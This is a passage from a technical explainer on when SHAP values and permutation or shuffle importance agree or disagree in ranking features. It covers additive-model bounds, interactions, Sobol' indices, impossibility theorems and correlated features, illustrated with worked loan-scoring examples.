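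If feature A's mean absolute SHAP is more than twice feature B's, A must rank above B on both measures. This is because A's shuffle score is at least A's mean absolute SHAP, while B's shuffle score is at most twice B's mean absolute SHAP. Likewise, if A's shuffle score is more than twice B's, A must also have the larger mean absolute SHAP.

Suppose four features have mean absolute SHAP values of 1.00, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10. Only the middle two are within a factor of two of each other, so only they can change places, and the Spearman correlation between the rankings is at least 0.8. But if ten features all have values between 0.10 and 0.19, the inequality allows any order, because no two values differ by a factor of two.

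The two calculations also have to use the same data. SHAP software measures effects against a background dataset. Parr and colleagues note that users can supply anything from a single row of column averages to the entire training set. If every applicant in the background has a low income and every applicant being explained has a high one, income gets a SHAP value of 2 in every row of the bank's linear score. But shuffling income among the applicants being explained doesn't change their scores. The upper bound still holds when the data differ in this way, because the triangle inequality works from any reference point, but the lower bound does not.

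### How the ratio depends on the type of feature

Where D falls between M and 2M depends on the shape of the effect's distribution. A two-valued feature with coefficient b and base rate p has an average effect of pb. A fraction p of the rows lies (1 − p)|b| from that average and the rest lie p|b| from it, so mean absolute SHAP is 2p(1 − p)|b|. Two random draws are |b| apart with probability 2p(1 − p) and equal otherwise, so the shuffle score is also 2p(1 − p)|b|.

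| Distribution of the effect | Mean absolute SHAP | Row-by-row shuffle score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values a distance b apart, base rate p | 2p(1 − p)b | 2p(1 − p)b | 1 |
| Evenly spread over a range of width w | w/4 | w/3 | 1.33 |
| Normal with standard deviation s | 0.80s | 1.13s | √2, or 1.41 |
| Zero, except +a or −a equally often in a fraction q of rows | qa | qa(2 − q) | 2 − q |

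For a normal distribution, the ratio is √2 because the difference between two independent draws is also normal, with a standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw.

The last row of the table comes close to the limit when q is small. Most rows have an effect of zero, which is also the average, so their SHAP values are zero and only the unusual rows contribute. In a shuffle, each unusual value counts twice, once in the row that loses it and once in the row that receives it. A rare two-valued feature differs because its unusual values all shift the average in one direction. Every ordinary row therefore gets a small SHAP value, and together these add up to as much as the large ones.

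If all the features in an additive model are two-valued, then, the two methods give not just the same ranking but the same numbers. If all of them are normal and the model is linear, the numbers differ by √2 throughout and the rankings still match. Trouble needs a mixture. Suppose the bank adds savings to its score, with a normal distribution and a coefficient of 0.5 per standard deviation:

- **Record** (two-valued, half of applicants clean, coefficient 1) has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.50 and a shuffle score of 0.50.
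- **Savings** has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.40 and a shuffle score of 0.56.

SHAP ranks record first and the shuffle ranks savings first because the two features are close enough in importance for a difference in shape to decide their order. Both calculations are correct, and the model has no interactions or correlations that could explain the disagreement.

### Squared changes

In an additive model, the two rankings can differ because both methods average absolute values. If both averaged squares instead, the rankings would have to be identical. A feature's mean squared SHAP value is the variance of its contribution to the prediction, and its swap importance would be the average squared difference between two independent draws of that contribution, which is exactly twice the variance.

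Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, use squares for this reason. Their version of permutation importance averages the prediction over the possible replacement values before taking the difference from the original prediction and squaring it. In an additive model, this score equals both the mean squared SHAP value and the variance of the partial dependence curve (the average prediction at each value of a feature). Laberge and colleagues say that guarantees about ranks are extremely difficult to obtain, which is fair for models in general, but the factor of two is a partial guarantee for additive models.

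Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly in *GRANITE* that explanations are simple, additive and consistent when features have no interactions or dependencies. But their definition of disagreement applies only to methods that measure the same kind of thing, such as single predictions or the variance of the output. It doesn't cover differences that come from squaring only one of the scores or from comparing distributions instead of rows.

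A comparison of the two rankings can easily mix squares and absolute values by accident. Permutation importance for a regression model usually means the rise in mean squared error. If the model's errors average zero at every value of the feature, that rise is exactly the mean squared change in output, while the standard SHAP ranking uses absolute values. Suppose one two-valued feature has a base rate of 0.5 and a coefficient of 1, and another has a base rate of 0.02 and a coefficient of 5. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.50 for the first and 0.20 for the second, while permutation importance is 0.50 and 0.98. The order reverses even though the two SHAP means differ by a factor of 2.5, because squaring gives more weight to rare, large changes.

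### Why the guarantee fails for output distributions

Half of the proof still holds for the Wasserstein distance. This distance matches outputs before and after the swap in the way that requires the least movement. Matching each row with itself is one option, so the Wasserstein score can never exceed the row-by-row score for the same swap. But it can be far smaller, and after a full shuffle of an independent feature it is zero apart from noise.

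An opposite-value swap gives a non-zero score, but the base rate affects that score in the opposite direction to mean absolute SHAP. In a linear model, changing a two-valued feature from 0 to 1 moves every output by b, so the distance between the two output distributions is |b|. The base-rate formula derived earlier therefore gives a Wasserstein score of r|1 − 2p||b|, while the mean absolute SHAP is 2p(1 − p)|b|. As p falls from 0.5 towards 0, the SHAP factor 2p(1 − p) falls from 0.5 towards 0, while the swap factor r|1 − 2p| rises from 0 towards r.

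A third score combines the opposite-value swap with a row-by-row comparison. Every selected row changes by |b|, so the average over all rows is r|b|, and the ranking depends only on the coefficient. The table compares the three scores for independent features at a swap ratio of 0.5.

| Feature | Base rate p | Coefficient b | Mean absolute SHAP | Opposite-value, Wasserstein | Opposite-value, row by row |
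|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.02 | 3 | 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.50 |

A has four times B's coefficient and about fifty times its mean absolute SHAP, yet the Wasserstein score puts B above A.

SHAP orders the three features A, C, B. The Wasserstein score orders them C, B, A, and the row-by-row score orders them C, A, B. The row-by-row ranking is reasonable for some purposes. C might be a past bankruptcy, which few applicants have but which counts heavily against those who do. An applicant who wants to know what could get a loan refused should look at |b|. Someone studying why applicants' scores vary should look at SHAP, because a bankruptcy explains little of that variation when 98% of applicants have none.

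The two rankings can be exact opposites when all features have the same coefficient, even in a linear model with independent features and no estimation error. For example, if five features have a coefficient of 1 and base rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.50, 0.48, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.18, while their Wasserstein scores are 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −1.

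The two rankings tend to agree when features have similar base rates. If every feature has the same base rate, other than 0.5, all three scores are proportional to |b| and the rankings match. If the base rates all lie between 0.1 and 0.3, the SHAP factor varies by at most 2.3 times and the Wasserstein factor by at most 2 times, so both methods must agree on any pair of features whose coefficients differ in size by more than a factor of 2.3.

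Openja and colleagues suggest that a feature with a high swap score and low SHAP importance is a candidate for removal, because the model would become fairer without losing much. B fits that description only because it is rare. A, which matters most to the model's output, would look free of bias.

### Both methods must explain the same output

A logistic regression is additive in log odds but not in probabilities, so the factor of two applies to it only if both SHAP and the shuffle use log odds. If SHAP uses log odds and the shuffle uses probabilities, the inequality does not constrain how the two rankings compare.

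The mismatch is easy to create. According to the documentation for SHAP's tree explainer, the "raw" output for a two-class model built with XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, is in log odds, and users must choose a separate setting to explain probabilities. Someone who computes SHAP values for the raw output but runs the swap test on predicted probabilities is comparing two different outputs.

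Suppose the bank's score is −1 + 2 × income + 8 × guarantor, half of the applicants have a high income, and 20% have a guarantor, independently of income.

| Method and output | Income | Guarantor | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, log odds | 1.00 | 2.56 | Guarantor |
| Row-by-row shuffle, log odds | 1.00 | 2.56 | Guarantor |
| Mean absolute SHAP, probability | 0.18 | 0.16 | Income |
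| Row-by-row shuffle, probability | 0.18 | 0.16 | Income |

A guarantor raises a low earner's log odds from −1 to 7, but the probability can only rise from 0.27 to almost 1. Half of that increase in log odds would have raised it to 0.95, so most of the coefficient of 8 has little effect on the probability. Income still changes the probability by 0.46 for the 80% of applicants who have no guarantor.

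The two methods give the same ranking when both use log odds or both use probabilities. Comparing SHAP in log odds with the shuffle in probabilities reverses the order, even though the SHAP values differ by more than a factor of two. An analyst who saw only those two rankings might suspect an interaction or a bug, but they differ only because the units do. Agreement on the probability scale is not guaranteed in general, because income and guarantor interact on that scale.

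### Simple effect curves on real data

Real models are rarely exactly additive, so a ranking built from separate effects can depart from SHAP's. Parr and colleagues used partial dependence curves to check how far it does in practice. To draw one, an analyst sets a feature to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. For an additive model, the curve minus its average is exactly the feature's SHAP value at each point, so the curve's average distance from zero after this subtraction, weighted by how common each value is, equals mean absolute SHAP. The shuffle score is the average vertical distance between two random points on the same curve.

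They trained random forests on two datasets, New York apartment rents and auction prices of bulldozers. Each forest explained about 86% of the variance in held-out prices. For 300 held-out records, they compared the average size of each feature's mean-centred curve with its mean absolute SHAP value, computed with 100 background records. For the top eight features, both the order and the sizes were very similar. They concluded that, at least for these examples, SHAP's complexity was unnecessary.

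The result is encouraging because the simple curves came close even though random forests can contain many interactions. It is also limited, because the comparison consists of bar charts for two datasets, with no correlation or measure of uncertainty. The charts leave out the lower-ranked features, twelve in the rent data and six in the bulldozer data.

Their explanation for the match is also slightly overstated. They point out that the average SHAP value at a given feature value lies on the mean-centred curve, and conclude that the sizes must be equal too. With interactions, SHAP values at the same feature value can be positive in some rows and negative in others. These values cancel in the curve but not in mean absolute SHAP. The close match on rents and bulldozers suggests little cancelling among the top features of those two forests, but it doesn't rule out cancelling in other cases.

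### Conditions and guarantees

The table covers exact interventional SHAP values for an additive model, with both methods applied to the same output and the same data.

| Comparison | Further conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP and row-by-row shuffle | None | Same order for any pair whose scores differ by more than a factor of two on either method |
| Mean absolute SHAP and row-by-row shuffle | All features two-valued | Identical scores |
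| Mean absolute SHAP and row-by-row shuffle | Linear model, all features normal | Identical rankings |
| Mean squared SHAP and mean squared change after a shuffle | None | Identical rankings |
| Mean absolute SHAP and mean squared change after a shuffle | Features of different shapes or base rates | None |
| Mean absolute SHAP and row-by-row opposite-value swap | Two-valued features with equal base rates | Identical rankings |
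| Mean absolute SHAP and opposite-value Wasserstein score | Independent two-valued features with equal base rates other than 0.5 | Identical rankings |
| Mean absolute SHAP and opposite-value Wasserstein score | Independent two-valued features with different base rates | None in general; the rankings can be exact opposites |
| Mean absolute SHAP and any output-distribution score after a full shuffle | Independent features | None; the swap ranking is noise |

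## What do interactions do to the two rankings?

When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, SHAP divides the interaction's effect equally among the features involved, while a row-by-row swap counts the whole effect for each of them. Two features that matter only in combination can therefore rank below a third feature on mean absolute SHAP and above it on a shuffle score, even if all the features are independent and every calculation is exact.

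### A model with a product

Take the model

f = X₁ × X₂ + 0.7 × X₃

where the three features are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. Changing X₁ from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2 if X₂ is +1 and lowers it by 2 if X₂ is −1, so on average X₁ has no effect.

The SHAP value of X₁ is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. If X₁ is revealed before X₂, it contributes nothing, because X₂ is equally likely to be −1 or +1 and the product X₁X₂ still averages zero. If X₁ is revealed after X₂, the product moves from an average of zero to its actual value. The two orders are equally likely and the position of X₃ makes no difference, so X₁ and X₂ each get half the product, which is +0.5 or −0.5. X₃ always contributes 0.7 times its value.

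Shuffling X₁ leaves its value unchanged in half of the rows. In the other half, X₁ changes sign and the output changes by 2, so the row-by-row score is 1. X₂ has the same score for the same reason. Shuffling X₃ changes half of the outputs by 1.4, so its score is 0.7.

The model's four possible outputs, −1.7, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.7, are equally common. Shuffling any one feature or swapping its values for their opposites keeps them equally common, so every output-distribution score is zero apart from noise.

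| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Row-by-row shuffle score | Output-distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

SHAP ranks X₃ first and the shuffle ranks it last. The same reversal happens for any coefficient of X₃ between 0.5 and 1.

Interactions among more features widen the gap. If the model multiplied four such features instead of two, SHAP would give each a quarter of the product, but each would still have a shuffle score of 1. X₃ would have 2.8 times the mean absolute SHAP value of each of these features, but a lower shuffle score. The factor-of-two guarantee rules this out for additive models.

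Only half of that guarantee holds when features interact. If features are independent, then for any model, a feature's mean absolute SHAP can't exceed its row-by-row shuffle score. Each step of the SHAP calculation compares the output at the feature's actual value with the output at a randomly drawn one, while the rest of the row mixes actual and drawn values. Because the features are independent, these mixed rows have the same distribution as real ones, so the average size of the changes equals the shuffle score. SHAP averages the changes before taking absolute values, which can't make the result larger. So a feature with a tiny shuffle score must have a tiny mean absolute SHAP, but a tiny mean absolute SHAP doesn't guarantee a tiny shuffle score.

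The zeros in the last column come partly from the balanced base rates, which make an output-distribution score zero for any independent feature. Changing the base rate of X₁ would still leave its score at zero, because as long as X₂ is balanced, the product is +1 in half of the rows however common +1 is in X₁. For example, a bank might have two equally busy branches, one that approves all the men and none of the women, and one that does the reverse. Gender affects every decision, but if both branches have the same mix of applicants, the bank approves half of them whether 50% or 90% are men, so swapping the recorded genders doesn't change the overall approval rate. Borgonovo's delta is also zero, because knowing an applicant's gender without the branch gives no information about the decision.

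Scoring each branch separately can reveal the problem. If 60% of the applicants are men, an opposite-value swap on half the rows lowers their share to 50%. Approvals then fall by 10 percentage points at one branch and rise by 10 at the other.

### Pure, partial and full effects

Functional decomposition, a technique from statistics, describes these differences for any model. It writes a prediction as a constant, plus a term for each feature alone, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the features together. For Ana, the loan applicant with a high income and a clean record, the terms are

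0.595 + 0.21 (income) + 0.095 (record) − 0.02 (income with record) = 0.88

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) sorts importance methods by how much of the interaction terms they include. A pure effect includes none, a partial effect splits each term equally among the features in it, and a full effect includes the whole of every term that contains the feature.

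| Effect | Calculation for Ana's income | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0.21 | 0.21 | Partial dependence |
| Partial | 0.21 − 0.02/2 | 0.20 | SHAP |
| Full | 0.21 − 0.02 | 0.19 | Prediction minus its average after a shuffle |

The three results are also the changes that income makes when it arrives first, on average over both orders, and last.

Laberge and colleagues had already used a decomposition of this kind to explain why partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance disagree. Herbinger and colleagues prove more generally that if two methods summarise the same quantity and fill in absent features in the same way, any difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interaction terms.

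None of the three treatments is a mistake. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) lists the fair division of interactions as an advantage of SHAP, and this division allows SHAP values to add up to the prediction. Full effects overlap because X₁ and X₂ each receive the entire product, but for some purposes the overlap is appropriate. If X₁ and X₂ were readings from two sensors, a fault in either would ruin the whole product, and a score based on half of it would understate the damage.

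### Sobol' indices and Shapley effects

Sensitivity analysis makes the same distinction with variances. When the features are independent, the terms of the decomposition are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Write σ² for the variance of the output and σ²(S) for the variance of the term belonging to a set of features S. Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, describes two measures introduced by the mathematician Ilya Sobol':

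- **First-order index:** σ²(i) / σ², the share of the variance that comes from feature i's own term.
- **Total index:** the sum of σ²(S) over every set S that contains i, divided by σ². It counts the feature's own term and all its interactions.

Owen compares the total index to the most damage an adversary could do by controlling that one feature.

The mean squared change in output after shuffling feature i is 2σ² times that feature's total index, so ranking features by either measure gives the same order. Terms that don't involve i stay the same and cancel when we subtract the new output from the old one. Each term that does involve i contributes its variance twice, once for the old value and once for the new.

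The Shapley formula can divide the variance too. The payoff v(S) is then the variance that the features in S explain, instead of a single prediction. Owen showed in 2014 that each feature receives

Σ σ²(S) / |S|

where the sum runs over the sets that contain the feature and |S| is the number of features in S. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) named this measure the Shapley effect in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. Dividing it by σ² gives a share of the variance. Since an equal share of an interaction's variance is more than none of it and less than all of it,

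first-order index ≤ Shapley effect ≤ total index

In the product model, the product has a variance of 1 and 0.7 × X₃ has a variance of 0.49, so σ² is 1.49. Shuffling X₁ produces a squared change of 4 in half of the rows and 0 in the rest, so the mean squared change is 2. Half of that, divided by σ², is 1/1.49, or 0.671. For X₃, the mean squared change is 0.98, and the same calculation gives 0.49/1.49, or 0.329.

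| Feature | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 0.336 | 0.671 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.336 | 0.671 |
| X₃ | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Sum | 0.329 | 1 | 1.671 |

Only the Shapley effects add up to 1, which *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) presents as an aid to ranking.

The inequality bounds shares of variance, so it does not apply to rankings by mean absolute SHAP. In the example, X₁ has a slightly larger Shapley effect than X₃ but a clearly smaller mean absolute SHAP, although both measures use the Shapley formula. X₁'s Shapley effect is half of the product's variance, while its SHAP value is half of the product itself, which has only a quarter of the variance. The mean squared SHAP value of X₁ is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.49 for X₃.

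The two measures can also differ without interactions, because variance gives more weight to rare, large effects than mean absolute SHAP does.

A weaker version of the additive guarantee holds for squared scores. If no interaction involves more than k features, SHAP divides each term by at most k, so a feature's mean squared SHAP lies between σ²T/k² and σ²T, where T is its total index. If all interactions are pairwise, two features whose total indices differ by more than a factor of four must appear in the same order on both squared measures. The total indices of X₁ and X₃ differ by a factor of two, so this bound does not rule out their reversal.

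*Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) notes that when inputs are independent, Shapley effects are worth calculating only if the gap between the first-order and total indices is large. It adds that if all the first-order and total indices together sum to 2, the model has no interactions beyond pairs. The indices in the example do sum to 2 (0.329 + 1.671).

The sum of the total indices is the average number of features in a term, weighted by the term's variance. It equals 1 for an additive model and 1.67 for the product model. Owen's slides give an estimate of 1.005 for a function of 500 variables. That function is so close to additive that how interactions are treated could hardly affect its variance shares.

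### Splitting the data into regions

Laberge and colleagues try to remove interactions instead of choosing between methods. In the product model, splitting the rows by the value of X₂ can do this. The model reduces to X₁ + 0.7 × X₃ where X₂ is +1, and to −X₁ + 0.7 × X₃ where X₂ is −1. Both are additive, and within each group SHAP and the shuffle give the same scores, 1 for X₁ and 0.7 for X₃.

X₂ scores zero in both groups because it never varies within them. Its importance now lies in how the groups are defined, which a reader who looked only at the two regional rankings would miss.

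Laberge and colleagues find such groups with a decision tree they call an FD-Tree. The algorithm tries many splits of the rows, each at a threshold on one feature. For each split, it measures how far the model is from additive within the two resulting regions, for example by the squared error left after adding up the features' separate effects. It keeps the split that leaves the model closest to additive and repeats the search inside each region. The SHAP values and other scores for a region use only that region's rows as background data.

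The experiments testing this trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on six datasets, using five random seeds for each combination, which gave 60 models. Each model was then fitted with FD-Trees using three splitting criteria at three depths, for 540 FD-Trees in total. The deepest had up to eight regions.

Disagreement falls in smaller regions partly because outputs vary less there, which shrinks all the scores and the differences between them. Even random splits reduced it. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared FD-Trees with both random splits and ordinary regression trees, which group rows with similar outputs. The regression trees produced the smallest scores, but the FD-Trees reduced disagreement the most. This is good evidence that removing interactions helped beyond shrinking the scores. Disagreement here is the squared distance between scores rather than a rank correlation,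 so the result doesn't show how often the rankings came to match.

The bike-rental data gives the clearest case of a ranking affected by interactions. In a random forest predicting hourly rentals, the working-day feature ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance by partial dependence. Every FD-Tree for this dataset split on working days first. The model predicted peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the effect of the hour depended heavily on the type of day.

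Herbinger and colleagues used GRANITE, a later method that generalises FD-Trees, to measure the reduction on the same bike data. They compared pure with full effects on held-out rows for boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest.

| Scores compared | Disagreement left after one level of splits | After two levels | After three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
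| Importance measured by prediction error | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |

SHAP includes part of each interaction, so narrowing the gap between pure and full effects also brings SHAP closer to both. The percentages probably overstate the benefit, because they include any reduction that came from smaller scores.

Splitting works best when an effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. A smooth interaction needs more regions. If X₂ were spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead of taking two values, splitting it at zero would leave a quarter of the variance of the product's interaction, and four equal regions would leave a sixteenth. Each region also needs its own ranking, which Laberge and colleagues acknowledge is harder for the reader. For people who want a single overview, they suggest showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side, because a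 wide gap between them can signal an interaction.

We can also group the features instead of the rows. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that once features are grouped, only interactions between the groups cause explanation methods to disagree. If we treat X₁ and X₂ as a single feature, SHAP gives the pair the whole product and a mean absolute value of 1. Shuffling the two columns together also gives 1. Both methods now rank the pair above X₃, but neither can compare X₁ with X₂.

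### Predicting a swap from one SHAP value

These comparisons average over many rows, but someone who receives a single SHAP value may want to know how that prediction would change if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, the SHAP value alone may be no better than a random guess at this.

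Their theorems cover methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and in an additive model each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model. The theorems also need three conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one. (Bilodeau and colleagues say that a proof for discrete features would work the same way if they had more than a few values.)
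- Some of the background data lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Under these conditions, every combination of SHAP value and behaviour near the feature's current value occurs in some model in the class. So a test that uses only the SHAP value can't distinguish models in which raising the feature helps from models in which it hurts. If the test correctly flags a fraction s of one kind of model in the worst case, it must also wrongly flag at least a fraction s of the other kind.

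A model with one feature shows why. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 and has a predicted repayment probability of 0.6. Half of the background applicants earn within $10,000 of that amount and also get 0.6, while the other half earn far more. If the model gives the high earners 0.2, the average prediction is 0.4 and the applicant's SHAP value is +0.2. If it gives them 1, the average is 0.8 and the SHAP value is −0.2. In both models, a $5,000 raise would leave the applicant's prediction at 0.6.

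The model's prediction could also rise or fall through 0.6 near the applicant's income. If the nearby incomes are evenly spread, neither slope changes the average prediction, so the SHAP value is the same in both cases even though a raise would have opposite effects. A SHAP value depends on the predictions for applicants with very different incomes, which don't affect what a small change in income does.

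Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' measured survival. That inference is not valid in general.

The theorem doesn't cover two-valued features, but interactions can cause the same failure there. Let f = X₁ × X₂ − 0.5 × X₁, again with balanced values of +1 and −1. When both features are +1, the SHAP value of X₁ is −0.5 from its own term plus 0.5 from its half of the product, for a total of zero. Yet swapping X₁ to its opposite value changes the output from 0.5 to −0.5. X₁ still gets a nonzero score in the SHAP ranking, because its SHAP value is 1 in size whenever X₂ is −1.

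The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they show that for very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, and for suitable background data, the SHAP value at x = 1 and the model's slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed.

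SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding features the output was sensitive to. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the current value, such as its gradient, did much better on some tabular tasks but failed on others. With 20 examples per dataset the estimates are noisy, but the pattern is what we would expect from the theorem. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) also finds that Shapley values can't reliably detect which features matter locally, even when the values are calculated exactly and the features are independent.

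The guarantees about rankings still hold, because they concern the effect of random replacements from the whole column, averaged over every row, not of any single replacement.

### Restricted classes of models

The impossibility result depends on the third condition, and it need not apply to a user who knows that the model is simple. In a linear model, dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the coefficient. For Ana's income, the coefficient is 1/0.5 = 2 in log odds, so changing her income to 0 must lower her score by 2. This method fails only when a person's value equals the average, because the SHAP value is then zero whatever the coefficient is.

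Günther, Szabados and colleagues generalize the reply in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). They ask whether an explanation rules out any patterns of predictions that the prediction alone leaves possible. A SHAP value rules out none if the model could be any decision tree, but it does rule out some if the model is limited to shallow trees. They conclude that explanations should come with more information about the model, such as how simple or stable it is.

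Their standard is deliberately low, though, since an explanation counts as informative if it sometimes narrows down how the model could label a random sample. Revealing the effect of a chosen swap requires much more. The type of restriction on the model also matters. Bilodeau and colleagues show that limiting how steeply the model can change does not by itself solve SHAP's problem.

A limit on how fast the model's output can change does help a user who can run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the features and recording the output, and they calculate how many tries are needed. In their example, the output can change no faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 random tries would detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The same formula gives five tries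 for a single feature.

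## What happens when features are correlated?

Several of the guarantees above assume independent features. When features are correlated, shuffling one creates rows that could not exist, such as a person aged 20 with 30 years of work experience. Interventional SHAP also runs the model on such rows, so the two rankings can agree because both methods share this fault.

### Implausible rows

If a dataset has three applicants aged 20, 35 and 50, with 0, 15 and 30 years of experience respectively, shuffling age can produce nine pairs of age and experience. Three are in the data, and three are possible but absent from it, such as a 50-year-old with no experience. The other three are impossible, because the person would have started work at the age of 5 or earlier. Interventional SHAP has the same problem. To explain the 20-year-old's prediction, it holds age at 20 and draws experience from all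 three applicants, so two of the three resulting pairs are impossible.

A model still returns a prediction for such a row, but its training data doesn't determine what that prediction should be. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling a pregnancy feature to measure its importance makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They simulated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients and gave two of them a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling ranked those two above three independent features with the same coefficient of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear regression, which extends the same straight line beyond the data.

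A simpler simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The outcome depended only on X₁, which was correlated with X₂. The forest's predictions followed X₁ where there was data. But for a row with a high X₁ and a low X₂, some trees predicted from the nearest rows with high X₁ and others from the nearest rows with low X₂. Shuffling X₂ created such rows and so changed the predictions, although X₂ had no effect on the outcome.

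SHAP can go wrong in the same way. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices, and it explained about 92% of the variance in held-out prices. The average house was worth 22.5. For a house with a predicted value of 6.0 in the same units, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448, and one of the rows used in the calculation had a prediction of −1,000. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so the predictions after shuffling were worse than guessing the average price for every house.

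SHAP and the shuffle still put the same four features at the top for this regression. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffle to realistic rows, the zoning score fell from 220 to 0.72 and the crime rate's from 95 to 0.65, so the agreement about those two features mostly reflected rows unlike real houses. Their neural network ranked the features in roughly the same order under both shuffles, though some of its scores were several times larger without the restriction.

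Openja and colleagues removed highly correlated features before training, which avoided the most unrealistic of these rows. They also limited how far a value may move, but the limit exempts two-valued features, so it would not block a row describing a pregnant man.

### Two models with a copied feature

The effects of correlation are clearest when one feature is an exact copy of another. This also happens in practice, such as when a temperature is recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*). Let X₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X₂ always equal X₁.

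The first model, f = X₁, has an average prediction of 0.5. Interventional SHAP gives X₁ the whole difference from that average, +0.5 or −0.5, and gives X₂ nothing. In conditional SHAP, knowing either feature reveals the other, so v is 0.5 with no features and X₁ with one or both. The feature added first gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature half, +0.25 or −0.25.

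The second model is f = X₁ − X₂, which outputs zero for every real row. Conditional SHAP gives both features zero, while interventional SHAP gives them +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. Shuffling either feature leaves half of the outputs at 0 and moves a quarter to −1 and a quarter to 1.

| Method | f = X₁: score of X₁ | f = X₁: score of X₂ | f = X₁ − X₂: score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
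| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shuffle, row by row | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle, output distribution (total variation) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In an additive model with two-valued features, interventional SHAP and the row-by-row shuffle must give identical scores, even if the model's output never varies.

The output-distribution score, in the last row of the table, gives stranger results. After a full shuffle, it is zero for any independent feature, so anything above zero, apart from noise, comes entirely from breaking the correlation. The score misses the feature that determines every prediction of the first model and detects features that make no difference to any real prediction of the second.

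### The case for fidelity to the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional answer. They treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output. To find what an input does, an analyst sets its value and leaves the other inputs alone, even if the features are correlated in the world. Observing X₁, by contrast, also gives information about a correlated X₂. If f = X₁ and X₂ is a copy of X₁, conditional SHAP assigns importance to X₂ even though the program never uses it. Janzing and colleagues therefore regard attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates as a mistake.

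Their experiments are weaker evidence than this argument. They used linear models and measured error as the departure from the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Interventional SHAP did better, but that formula is the interventional SHAP value for a linear model, so the result followed from the definition of error.

Chen and colleagues ran a more practical test with a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values, and recorded the predicted risk. The interventional ranking lowered the risk much faster. This result also follows largely from the formula, but it is relevant to refused applicants, who want to know what to change.

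The model f = X₁ − X₂ also illustrates a limitation of conditional SHAP. If a clerk mistyped a value in one of the two columns, the output would change from 0 to 1 or −1, but conditional SHAP does not reveal this sensitivity.

But even interventional SHAP does not reliably show whether a model uses a feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model of two features whose data lie on a ring. The predictions depend on both features, but one has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring. This happens because the calculation also uses points off the ring, where the researchers chose the model's outputs to cancel that feature's effect. A row-by-row shuffle would still give the feature a positive score.

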